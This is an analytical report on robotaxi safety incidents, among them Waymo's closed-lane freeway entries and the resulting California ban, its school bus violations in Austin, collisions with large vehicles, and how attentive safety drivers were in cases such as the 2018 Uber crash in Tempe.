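- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and it responds better to emergency vehicles there.
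- Waymo identifies planned construction zones better, to keep cars from entering them.
- Remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered one.

Most of these measures depend on the ADS detecting that it may be in a construction zone. If it does not, it will not slow down, and the better response to emergency vehicles will not apply either. The work on planned closures does not depend on detection, because staff can keep a car away from a closure that its sensors would have missed, but it works only for closures that Waymo knows about in time.

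Remote assistance is a weak safeguard at freeway speed. A car traveling at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, and an assistant may need that long to understand the scene. The assistant has more time if the car has slowed or stopped, but in that case the ADS has already detected a problem.

### Eleven more entries and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which drew on the company's recall documents. Three more followed on November 9.

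On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to a DMV statement quoted in KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the cars entered on separate occasions, which would make it harder to explain the entries as one car following another. If Waymo counts each car as one incident, as it did in the spring, the Burlingame entries account for three of the first eight incidents.

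The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back all the vehicles behind them while a crew cleared debris from the road. A driverless Waymo passed the held traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. A traffic break has no cones or fixed position, so the ADS has to infer the closure from how the patrol cars are driving.

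On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The restriction became public on November 17. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May entries.

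The ban has no end date. CBS News reported that the DMV won't consider lifting it until Waymo provides evidence that its cars recognize hazards such as work zones and emergency vehicles and react to them properly. Safety researcher Philip Koopman approved of the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before," according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He said it would hurt Waymo's airport business because San Francisco's airport is awkward to reach on surface streets.

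Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed two recalls with NHTSA. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, which includes both fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

| Recall | Problem | Remedy at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 26E086 | A car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | Software still in development; no driverless freeway trips in the meantime |
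| 26E087 | A car may not stay stopped for a person directing traffic by hand | Software update completed on November 6 |

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out the hand-signal update in mid-September, four months after the May crash. The paperwork came later, partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Inside or outside the ODD?

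A closed lane seems clearly outside the ODD. Robotaxis are not designed to carry passengers at speed among road workers, and Waymo tried to keep its cars away from the closures it knew about.

But the cars were in open lanes, on freeways where Waymo had chosen to offer rides, when they met the cones and signs. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objects to treating such encounters as rare, since construction occurs daily on American freeways. Staying out of closed lanes is part of freeway driving, so entering one is a driving error within the ODD, just as running a red light would be in a city.

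Each entry is better read as two failures. The first was a driving failure inside the ODD, when the car crossed the cones or passed the closure sign. Once in the closed lane, the car was in conditions it was not built for and should have slowed down and left or stopped. It continued at speed, so the second failure was that it did not detect that it had left the ODD and perform the fallback. Waymo's June remedy fits this reading because it included measures to keep the cars out and others for a car already inside.

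The Phoenix closures are a partial exception. They were planned, so the company could have blocked the ramps in its routing software. Its failure to do so was operational, but the ADS still drove past the signs.

An ODD that excluded only closed lanes would still depend on the car detecting them. Until Waymo's cars can do that reliably, the only boundary the company can enforce is the one it adopted in November, which excludes all freeways.

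### Why the June remedy did not hold

Press accounts of recall 26E086 give few details about the cause. Reuters reported only that a car may enter a closed freeway lane in "unusual circumstances" and continue driving there. The system's dependence on recognizing closures is a plausible explanation, because if the new software missed one, nearly all the other protections would have been bypassed.

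Waymo's improved response to emergency vehicles may never have taken effect in the I-280 incident. According to the July filing, the improvement applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break to clear debris is not a construction zone. The car did have a chance to respond to patrol cars with flashing lights directly ahead, which suggests that Waymo had tied the improvement too closely to the incidents in May.

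The same thing had happened in the spring, when Waymo improved its handling of known closures after cars in Phoenix missed ramp signs, and a month later cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo's November recall concerns closed lanes rather than construction zones and adds the sixth-generation system, so the company may now see the problem as broader than it did in June. NHTSA has a similar question about Waymo's earlier fix for cars that pass stopped school buses.

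It is also possible that the update helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The counts are similar, but the amount of driving probably differed, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its California service area in August. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn period, the rate per mile fell by more than half. A rate per closure encountered would be more useful, but neither Waymo's June and July filings nor the reports on the November recall give the number of closures the cars encountered.

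The dates are also hard to interpret. Public freeway rides resumed at the end of July, and the first entries in the new count date from October or later. The software might have worked for two months until the cars met an unfamiliar kind of closure, or Waymo's review may go back only to October 1.

A lower rate would not have been enough for the DMV's purposes. Waymo had told NHTSA that it had fixed a defect, and then at least three of its cars entered an active work zone on the same highway in one day. Waymo had begun returning to freeways nine days after first installing the software. The filing does not include the number of work zones the software handled correctly in those nine days, which would have been the best evidence that the remedy worked.

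### What the absence of collisions shows

Waymo replies that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. This is partly reassuring, because an ADS that fails to recognize a lane closure can still detect a truck or a worker in the lane and brake or steer around them. Collision avoidance may have worked in all eleven cases.

However, eleven entries without a collision are too few to rule out a collision risk of nearly one in four per entry. At a 24% risk, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in eleven entries (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). This calculation treats the entries as independent. If several cars drove into the same closure at a quiet moment, the eleven entries provide even less evidence. A work zone can also contain hazards that are harder to detect than a truck, such as a trench or missing pavement.

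Waymo also points to its overall record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Those figures cover all of its driving without a human at the wheel, so a good record on city streets could hide a poor one near freeway closures. They are a reason to let Waymo keep operating on surface streets, as the DMV has done, but they do not establish that its cars are safe around people repairing a freeway.

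### What safety drivers can find out

Waymo told the Associated Press that it was still testing on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel". Freedom Bunker describes the California order as applying to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, which would allow testing with safety drivers to continue there. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* mentions such testing only outside California.

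When a safety driver stops the car from entering a closed lane, engineers can check the logs to see whether the ADS had classified the lane as closed and which path the planner had chosen at the time of the takeover. If that path ran between two cones, they have found a fault without endangering a road crew. Early takeovers are harder to interpret. A cautious driver may take the wheel 200 meters before the cones, when the ADS might still have recognized them, but waiting to find out would risk the workers' lives.

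Testing can show that the problem is solved only if the cars encounter enough closures. To be 95% confident that its software enters a closed lane less than once in every 10,000 closures, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 30,000 closures without a failure. A hundred test cars could do that in 60 nights if each encountered five closures a night, which is feasible for a company that plans its routes to include published roadworks.

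Ordinary mileage would be much less informative. The DMV requires 25,000 miles with a safety driver for a change to a driverless permit. If the cars met a closure every 50 miles, those miles would include 500 closures. Handling all 500 without a failure would show, at the same level of confidence, only that the software fails less than about once in 170 closures. At that rate, a fleet that met thousands of closures a week could fail many times a month.

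Planned roadworks are also the easiest closures to find. Test cars will seldom encounter a traffic break, or an officer who gives an instruction and then disappears behind crossing traffic. Waymo can stage such scenes on a closed course with staff playing the police, but only if it anticipates them. Its June improvements in handling emergency vehicles did not prevent the I-280 incident.

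## Encounters with trucks, buses and other large vehicles

A company cannot mark on a map where its cars will meet a bus pulling out or a truck reversing into an alley, as it can with many closed lanes, so the ADS has to deal with these vehicles as it meets them. It does this in stages: detection finds a vehicle, tracking follows it, prediction estimates where it will go next, and planning chooses the car's path. In most of the cases below, the ADS had detected the large vehicle and the error came at a later stage.

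| What the large vehicle does | What the ADS may get wrong | Stage | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides people or signals | Drives as if the hidden space were empty | Detection, planning | Santa Monica, 2026 |
| Bends at a joint | Predicts one section from the other | Tracking, prediction | Cruise, 2023 |
| Swings wide before a turn | Mistakes the swing for a lane change | Prediction | None in the recalls discussed here |
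| Reverses toward the car | Stops and waits in its path | Prediction, planning | Las Vegas, 2017 |
| Travels at an angle behind a tow truck | Expects it to go where it points | Prediction | Waymo, 2023 |
| Keeps going when a car pulls out | Expects it to yield | Prediction | Google, 2016 |
| Creates a legal duty to stop | Drives on too early | Planning | Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 |

### Hidden people and moving joints

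On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA. The car had been traveling at 17 mph, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The child had minor injuries. A bus or delivery truck would have blocked more of the car's view of the child than the SUV did.

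Cameras and lidar cannot see through a truck, so the planner has to allow for what may be behind it. Suppose a pedestrian could step out at a distance d ahead of the car. The car can stop in time only if

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car that may have only 5 meters can travel at about 15 mph. With 10 meters it can travel at about 22 mph. A planner that slowed to 15 mph beside every parked truck would hold up traffic all day, so engineers have to decide how likely a hidden pedestrian must be before the car slows down. In Santa Monica there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off, which were good reasons to slow down before any child appeared.

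Software can also fail to detect the truck itself. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road to Safety* recounts two fatal crashes in Florida in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, drove under a trailer crossing its path. In the 2016 crash, the car was traveling at 74 mph when the system failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from the bright sky. In 2019, the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed it for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic. Neither car had an ADS, and robotaxis with lidar have a second way to detect a pale trailer.

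Articulated trucks are harder to predict than rigid ones. When the tractor turns, the trailer's wheels follow a tighter curve. In a long, steady turn, if the hitch follows a circle of radius R and the trailer's axle is a distance L behind it, the axle follows a circle of radius √(R² − L²). If R is 15 meters and L is 12 meters, the axle's radius is 9 meters, so the trailer's wheels run 6 meters inside the path of the hitch. Truck drivers swing left before a tight right turn to keep those wheels off the curb. An ADS that predicts the truck's path from the motion of its cab alone may classify the swing as a lane change and move into the space on the right, which the trailer is about to fill.

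### Mountain View and Las Vegas

On February 14, 2016, a Google test car with a safety driver was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path near the curb, so it stopped, then began to move back toward the center of the wide lane. A public bus was approaching from behind at about 15 mph. The car, moving at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus. Nobody was hurt.

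Google reported that the ADS had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The safety driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down, so did not intervene. A human backup adds little protection when the human makes the same prediction as the software. This error also would not have appeared in a count of interventions before the crash.

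Google replayed the scene and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The change makes sense because a bus driver with standing passengers has good reason not to brake hard. But it may also make a car wait a long time for a gap when a bus driver would have let it in.

On November 8, 2017, a tractor-trailer hit a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public around a short downtown loop. The shuttle, built by Navya and operated by Keolis, had seven passengers and an attendant aboard. As the truck reversed across the street toward an alley, the shuttle's ADS detected it and slowed, and the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The attendant understood the danger but lacked the means to avoid it. The truck kept reversing, and one of its front tires scraped the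 stationary shuttle. No one was injured.

According to the NTSB's brief on the collision, the truck driver expected the shuttle to stop far enough away to let him finish his maneuver. The attendant could have moved the shuttle with a handheld controller, but it was in a storage compartment at one end of the cabin. The NTSB named the truck driver's maneuver and his expectation as the cause, and the attendant's not having manual control within easy reach as a contributing factor. Keolis then required its attendants to keep the controller at hand.

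The shuttle's stop resembled a minimal risk condition. Stopping works when a hazard ahead stays in place, but it leaves the vehicle in the path of anything moving toward it. The emergency button could only stop the shuttle, which the ADS was already doing. Moving the shuttle out of the way required someone to back it up.

### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The articulated bus, which had two rigid sections joined by a flexible one, had just pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. Cruise said the ADS detected both rigid sections at first, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front. The ADS kept predicting the rear section's movement from the expected movement of the hidden front section, and the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

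The rear of the bus was visible throughout. A much simpler system that only measured the distance to the nearest surface ahead might have braked sooner. Tracking a bus as two linked sections usually improves prediction, because the front shows where the rear will go. But once the front was out of view, Cruise's software gave too much weight to its inferred position.

Cruise updated its fleet within two days and filed a recall covering 300 vehicles. It told regulators that the same collision would not recur. Its cars drove without a human for only about seven more months before California suspended its permits, which was too short a time to test that claim because such failures are rare.

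On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so that the pickup straddled a center turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car struck the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

Waymo attributed both collisions to the persistent mismatch between the pickup's orientation and that of the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point, so heading normally helps predict where they will go. But if a vehicle moves at 25 mph while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, a prediction based on its heading will be off to one side by nearly 4 meters after one second, more than the width of a typical lane. The autonomous car may then plan a path through space that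 the vehicle will occupy.

The second collision is very unlikely to have been bad luck, because another car running the same software met the same pickup and made the same error. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between December 20 and January 12, then recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024. Its seven recalls since then concern a utility pole, gates and chains, school buses, floodwater, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. None has the prediction of a towed or articulated vehicle as its stated defect.

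This is moderately good evidence that Waymo fixed the problem, since its fleet has grown roughly tenfold and must have passed many tow trucks. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Recalls also don't cover faults that a safety driver caught during testing. California's disengagement reports had a field for describing each cause but none for the type of vehicle involved, so any total for trucks and buses depends on how companies worded their entries.

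### A courtesy rule and a stopped school bus

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. The arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. The ADS has to distinguish a bus signaling this way from one stopped at a red light, and keep waiting for it even if the road looks clear.

Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses and then left too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces this to two pieces of software that were each reasonable alone. One discouraged the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The other, in a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in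 the bus's way. The car then drove past the stop arm to clear the way.

The courtesy rule was already in the software and had not caused this behavior before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have found that it predicted most vehicles better but missed its effect on a planning rule that used its output.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. On September 22, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the arm had retracted. The event drew no citation, but Waymo found it through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first caused by this defect.

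A news report described another encounter on the same date, in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, as well as the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper. The recall report does not give a city for its September 22 event, and it describes a car slowing to 5 mph, which does not obviously match a car that stopped and drove around a bus.

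ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo gave a different explanation for Atlanta. The company said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children. That angle could explain why the car started to move, but it explains less well why the car then drove around the front of the bus and along the side that carries the stop arm.

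NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Waymo's engineers had noticed an increase in such events and found the defect that month. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of schedule, and it installed the update between November 5 and 17. After the update, the ADS no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 systems, on December 10.

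### Counting violations in Austin

Most of the public evidence comes from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor reviews the footage, and district police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated November 20, reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

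The district said that five of the 19 school bus violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The last of the 19 violations was on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until November 17. The district could fairly complain that Waymo's letter had given it the wrong impression.

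The seven violations after the update are much harder to explain away. Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports others on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. The NTSB lists one more on January 14, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on March 25. Harris (2026), a consultant, counted 25 violations in all by April, one fewer than the total from these reports.

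On December 19, a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop in front of an adult and a child who were crossing toward a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos a local station had counted by then.

Seven violations in about 14 school weeks is one every two weeks, a third of the earlier rate. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and the district's complaint that the problem persisted are therefore both plausible. To learn more, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot in early December and tested them for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. Two or three violations occurred after those tests.

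The recalled defect also cannot account for every violation before the update, so fixing it could leave other causes in place. The 19 Austin violations began on August 19, nearly a month before the faulty release was widely deployed. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from September 25, so it does not explain at least seven of the Austin violations. Atlanta's schools had recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

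### A human answered "No"

Examining the planner alone would not have revealed the cause of the January 12 violation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 am on a road with a 35 mph limit. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

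The ADS then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended. The ADS had detected enough to stop the car and ask the right question, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the arms to retract.

Requests for confirmation left cars waiting too long in the San Francisco power cut, but here a prompt answer to a request sent the car past children. A better arrangement might let an assistant tell a car to keep waiting but require the ADS to detect that the arm has retracted before moving the car, at least while its own sensors still indicate a stop signal. That would sometimes leave a car waiting behind an ordinary yellow bus, which is a much smaller harm.

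The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this area. Austin's cameras caught more than 7,000 people in the period for which district police compared them with Waymo's 24. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford replied that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

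Both comparisons have problems. Waymo is one registered owner with a whole fleet, so it will collect repeat citations more easily than a person with one car. Harris calculated that a Waymo was 65 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to pass a bus illegally, but he compared vehicles rather than miles driven, and a robotaxi may drive all day. The useful measure is illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. The claim of superiority remains unproven without a figure for Austin and one for human drivers on the same streets.

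Pickford's comparison is stronger as a point about learning. A driver who gets a ticket usually changes how they drive, and a company that can update every car at once should be able to do better.

### The federal query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

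NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the software update does not match the school districts' public counts. Austin recorded 19 violations before Waymo completed the update and seven after it. Atlanta had six by mid-November 2025 and nine by the following January, according to Education Week (2026), so at most about ten of the two districts' 35 violations came after the update. NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny, a small site that examined the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the filing lists eight Austin citations but withholds both the number of incidents reported by the manufacturer and the total. Incidents that Waymo reported may well account for the difference.

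Waymo's statement may also be true. If the rate in Austin had stayed at one violation every two weeks, the city could have expected about ten more in the roughly 20 school weeks from late March to early November. Having none would be very unlikely by chance, so something probably improved in the spring, whether in the software, the instructions to remote assistants or the routes. However, citations miss some violations. The first event Waymo linked to the defect did not produce one, and districts without cameras on every bus will miss more. The majority that NHTSA counted could have come between November 2025 and March 2026, in which case the first remedy was inadequate and a later, less public one worked better.

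### Why the ODD offers little protection here

The encounters in Mountain View, Las Vegas, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin all happened on ordinary streets where the companies had chosen to run their vehicles. In Austin on January 12, the weather was clear, the road was dry and the light was good, so a runtime monitor comparing those conditions with a typical ODD would have raised no alarm. The towed pickup was the most unusual of the vehicles encountered, but a company whose ODD includes city streets and doesn't exclude tow trucks has accepted that its cars will encounter some badly towed vehicles.

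The Tesla crashes are the main exception. Tesla intended the steering feature for highways without cross traffic, but both cars were on roads where trucks could turn across their path. After the 2019 crash, the NTSB criticized Tesla for failing to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. Enforcing a limit on road type could have prevented those deaths, because the car can use a map to identify roads with cross traffic before reaching them.

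A map cannot do the same for an articulated bus. As with closed lanes, a car whose ODD excluded these buses would still have to recognize them, and avoiding one takes most of the skills needed to drive behind it.

A claim that an ADS is safe within its ODD needs evidence of how the system handles buses, trailers and tow trucks, even if the written ODD never mentions them. Miles driven within the ODD's limits on area, speed and weather are poor evidence of that safety unless the cars also encountered enough of these vehicles.

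School buses are easier to avoid because they run at known hours. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, although it had accepted a comparable restriction when it took its cars off freeways. The request would have cut more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours, and some riders would have driven themselves past the same buses instead. Even so, once the violations continued into December, temporarily avoiding the streets and times with the most school bus stops would have been a proportionate response, and Waymo had the routing controls to do it.

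## How safety drivers intervene and when they fail to

When a test car makes a mistake inside its ODD, as in most of the encounters with large vehicles, the safety driver has to correct it, often within two or three seconds.

### The time an intervention takes

An intervention has five steps. The driver notices a sign of trouble, judges what will happen if the ADS keeps driving, decides to take over, and moves a hand or foot to the controls. The vehicle then needs time to slow down or turn. The intervention prevents a crash if

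t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ ≤ T

where t₁ to t₅ are the lengths of the five steps and T is the time from the first sign of trouble to the collision.

An alarm shortens the first step. The NTSB describes two kinds in the cars Uber was testing in 2018. If the car was about to leave its mapped area, an alert sounded before the ADS switched off. If a sensor or the software failed suddenly, the alert sounded only as the ADS switched off. Neither kind helps when the ADS is working normally but its model of the scene is wrong.

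In that case the first sign may be that the car has not begun to brake. Suppose a test car is approaching a stopped truck at 40 mph and normally brakes at 3 meters per second squared. It should start braking when it is 3 seconds from the truck at its current speed. If it does not, the driver can still stop in time by braking hard, at 9 meters per second squared, but must start by the time the car is 1 second away. That leaves 2 seconds to notice, judge, decide and act. If engineers tune the ADS to brake later, at 5 meters per second squared, a driver who waits to see whether it will brake has only 0.8 seconds.

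The NTSB's data from one Uber test drive in Tempe, Arizona, include two real takeovers by the same operator. In the first, an alert told her that the ADS was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the second, she looked up from her phone to find a pedestrian in front of the car. She began steering about 1 second after looking up and braked about 1.7 seconds after. An attentive driver should be faster, but a modest improvement on 1.7 seconds would not be enough to brake within 0.8 seconds.

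Drivers can gain time by taking over before they are sure that the ADS has failed. This is usually the right choice on a public road, though some of these interventions will be unnecessary. A takeover can also cause a crash. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test vehicle's lane.

### Why attention falls as failures become rarer

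People who monitor a reliable machine gradually stop monitoring it well. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when the system seldom fails, so a safety driver becomes less likely to catch a given failure as the ADS improves.

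Long gaps between emergencies help explain why safety drivers stop watching the road. At an average of 25 mph, a driver who has to intervene every 1,000 miles faces one emergency in about 40 hours, or roughly one a week. If the car needs intervention only every 100,000 miles, the driver may wait 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. During that time the driver can look away thousands of times without consequence, and each uneventful glance away makes the next one seem safer.

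Uncaught failures equal total failures multiplied by the share the driver misses. The figures in the table are made up, and a "rescue" is a takeover needed to prevent a likely crash.

| The ADS needs rescuing once every | The driver misses | Successful rescues per million miles | Uncaught failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 98 | 2 |
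| 100,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 miles | All | 0 | 1 |

An ADS that needs the safety driver to intervene every 100,000 miles is a hundred times better than one that needs it every 1,000, but people on the street are no safer, because one intervention per million miles still fails. At 10,000 miles they are worse off, because the driver's attention has declined faster than the ADS has improved. The company would see successful interventions fall from 999 to 9 per million miles, which looks like steady progress.

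California's test cars drove roughly 4.8 million miles with safety drivers in the year to November 2025. At a rate of one uncaught failure per million miles, they would have had about five such failures.

The miss rate may also rise for reasons besides boredom. Engineers fix the common, obvious failures first, so those that remain are often stranger or give less warning. In some of them, the safety driver may also misjudge the situation, as in Mountain View, where Google's driver expected the bus to yield and the software predicted that it would.

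A company cannot easily measure how often its safety drivers miss a fault. It could stage faults on a closed course, but it would need about 3,000 with no misses to be 95% confident that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. Drivers who expect a staged fault every few minutes would also be far more alert than drivers in their second year of uneventful driving, so even a perfect score would overstate their performance on the road.

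### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with one operator, and its ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and a camera facing the operator.

| Time | What the ADS did | What the operator did |
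|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | Classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
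| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle in the SUV's path, found it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second pause in braking | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
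| 0.02 s | Switched off when the operator took the wheel | Began steering left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Braked |

The ADS tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but failed to predict her path correctly. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. As a result, it never recognized that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the ADS to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

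Uber had introduced the one-second pause, or "action suppression," because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the ADS waited while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. It depended on the operator during the pause but did not alert her when the pause began. Afterward, the ADS would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

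Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber had limited how quickly the ADS could increase its braking, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed deceleration of 7 meters per second squared. If it had started braking with 1.2 seconds left, the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, instead of 39. The ADS lost far more time in the preceding four seconds, when it failed to predict her path. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

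Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo builds into the car, partly because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. This left the operator as the only backup. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

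The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction.

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The lower figure accounts for the curve the SUV was leaving, because drivers tend to watch their own lane in curves. The estimate is cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. The SUV could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, so a driver who saw Herzberg on leaving the curve had a little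 under 3 seconds to start braking.

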